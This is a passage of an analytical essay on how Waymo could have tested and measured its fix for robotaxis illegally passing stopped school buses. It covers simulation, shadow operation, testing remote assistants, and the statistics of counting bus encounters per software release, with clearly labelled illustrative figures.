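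In simulation, engineers could take one such stop and change the bus's lane, the direction from which the car approaches and how much of the stop arm a parked van hides. They should also vary how long the bus waits. If every simulated stop lasts 20 seconds, a fault that appears after 40 seconds won't show up. The movements of the other vehicles matter too, because the August fault came from predictions of what they would do. That fault might appear only when the bus rolls forward slightly, as a real bus may, so a simulation with a motionless bus could miss it.

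Waymo could have used shadow operation, running the new version in the background while trained drivers took the cars past school buses. If the driver waits at a bus with active signals and the software commands the car to go, the software is almost certainly wrong. Waymo could have counted these mistakes in real traffic, including in glare and queues.

It would also take time. At the district's average of 1.5 passes a week, leaving the faulty old version in control for two more weeks would have meant about three more passes in Austin alone. Waymo could have avoided this by suspending driverless service during bus hours until the test was over.

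The parking lot provided real lights, stop arms and cameras, which is useful because lights can differ between makes of bus. But it didn't reproduce a five-lane street with other drivers passing the bus. The session was also too short to serve as an acceptance test. If each approach took five minutes, two cars could complete 96 in four hours. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 200 stopped buses a week in Austin, a figure invented for illustration. At 1.5 passes a week, the failure rate is 0.75%, and even the faulty version would have a 49% chance of completing 96 approaches without a mistake.

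### The assistant's answer

None of these tests would have caught the 12 January mistake unless it included the remote assistant, who was part of the system on the road. This illustrates the premise that a team must test the whole system it deploys, including the people who assist the vehicles.

In replay, the new version might send its question to the remote assistant at a different moment, when the recorded answer no longer fits. In simulation, somebody has to supply the answer, and a script that always gives the right one removes the possibility of human error. In shadow operation, nobody answers the question unless the company assigns people to do so. A remote assistant could have taken part in the parking-lot session, but an assistant who knows that the test involves school buses will probably be more alert than usual.

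Even a small error rate among the assistants would lead to illegal passes. Suppose the cars ask for help at 5% of stopped buses, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 2% of those questions. The cars would then illegally pass one bus in every 1,000, even if the software made no mistakes of its own. With 3,000 encounters a week across the country, that is three illegal passes a week.

To measure the real error rate, Waymo could mix recorded scenes into its assistants' normal shifts without telling them which ones are tests. The assistants would need the same picture quality, time pressure and number of cars as usual. Waymo should count wrong "No" answers separately from wrong "Yes" answers, because a wrong "No" can send a car past children, while a wrong "Yes" usually only causes a needless wait. The test might also show why people get it wrong. The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's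 answer. The image may have been unclear, in which case more training would do little to help.

In a letter dated 3 December, almost six weeks before the January pass, NHTSA (2025) had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed.

### Which encounters to count

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update shows that robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses, but not whether they did so less often, because the two periods differ greatly in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, while the period from then until the query lasted almost a year. If NHTSA had identified 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 35 school weeks, for example, most would have come after the update, but the weekly number would have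 fallen from 2.2 to 0.9.

Austin's figures have the same problem. The district counted 19 passes in about 13 weeks and five more in the next eight, but the second period included holidays, and the number of Waymo cars near schools may have changed. The table uses an invented figure of 200 encounters a week for the first period and three possible totals for the second.

| Period | Passes | Encounters (invented) | Share of encounters with a pass |
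|---|---|---|---|
| Until 20 November | 19 | 2,600 | 0.73% |
| Next eight weeks, same traffic throughout | 5 | 1,600 | 0.31% |
| Next eight weeks, three of them holidays | 5 | 1,000 | 0.50% |
| Next eight weeks, holidays and fewer Waymo cars near schools | 5 | 600 | 0.83% |

The same five passes could mean that the failure rate had more than halved or that it had risen slightly. Telling which requires knowing, for each software release, how many times a Waymo car met a bus with active signals and had to stop. That count must include buses the software failed to recognise, because otherwise it would leave out the worst failures.

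Cameras on all 519 of Austin's school buses independently record illegal passes, but they aren't meant to count the vehicles that wait. If the buses also log where and when they extend their stop arms, someone could match those logs with the positions of Waymo's cars to count both the cars that passed and those that waited.

An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the 0.75% failure rate requires about 6,200 encounters under each release. At 200 a week, Austin would have had only about 1,800 during the nine weeks in which the faulty release was in wide use. National data could be enough. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's safety chief said its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". At 3,000 a week, two weeks under each release would be about enough, if failure rates were similar nationwide.

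In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the total number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would combine encounters before and after the update. It requested the exact software version for each incident. If it had also requested the version for each encounter, it could have calculated a failure rate for each release.

Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Checking this claim, too, requires a count of encounters with stopped buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or roughly 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of that half-year total, so its cars would have a better record than other drivers only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

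The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's most recent claim, that it has made "significant improvements" and received no citations since March 2026. If that meant no passes in 20 school weeks in Austin, at 200 encounters a week, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.075%, a tenth of the assumed earlier rate. However, a pass doesn't always lead to a citation. Waymo received none for the first known pass caused by the August fault, which it found through its own monitoring. And if the company has kept changing its software since November 2025, a clean record from March onwards would be evidence about the later versions, not the original fix.
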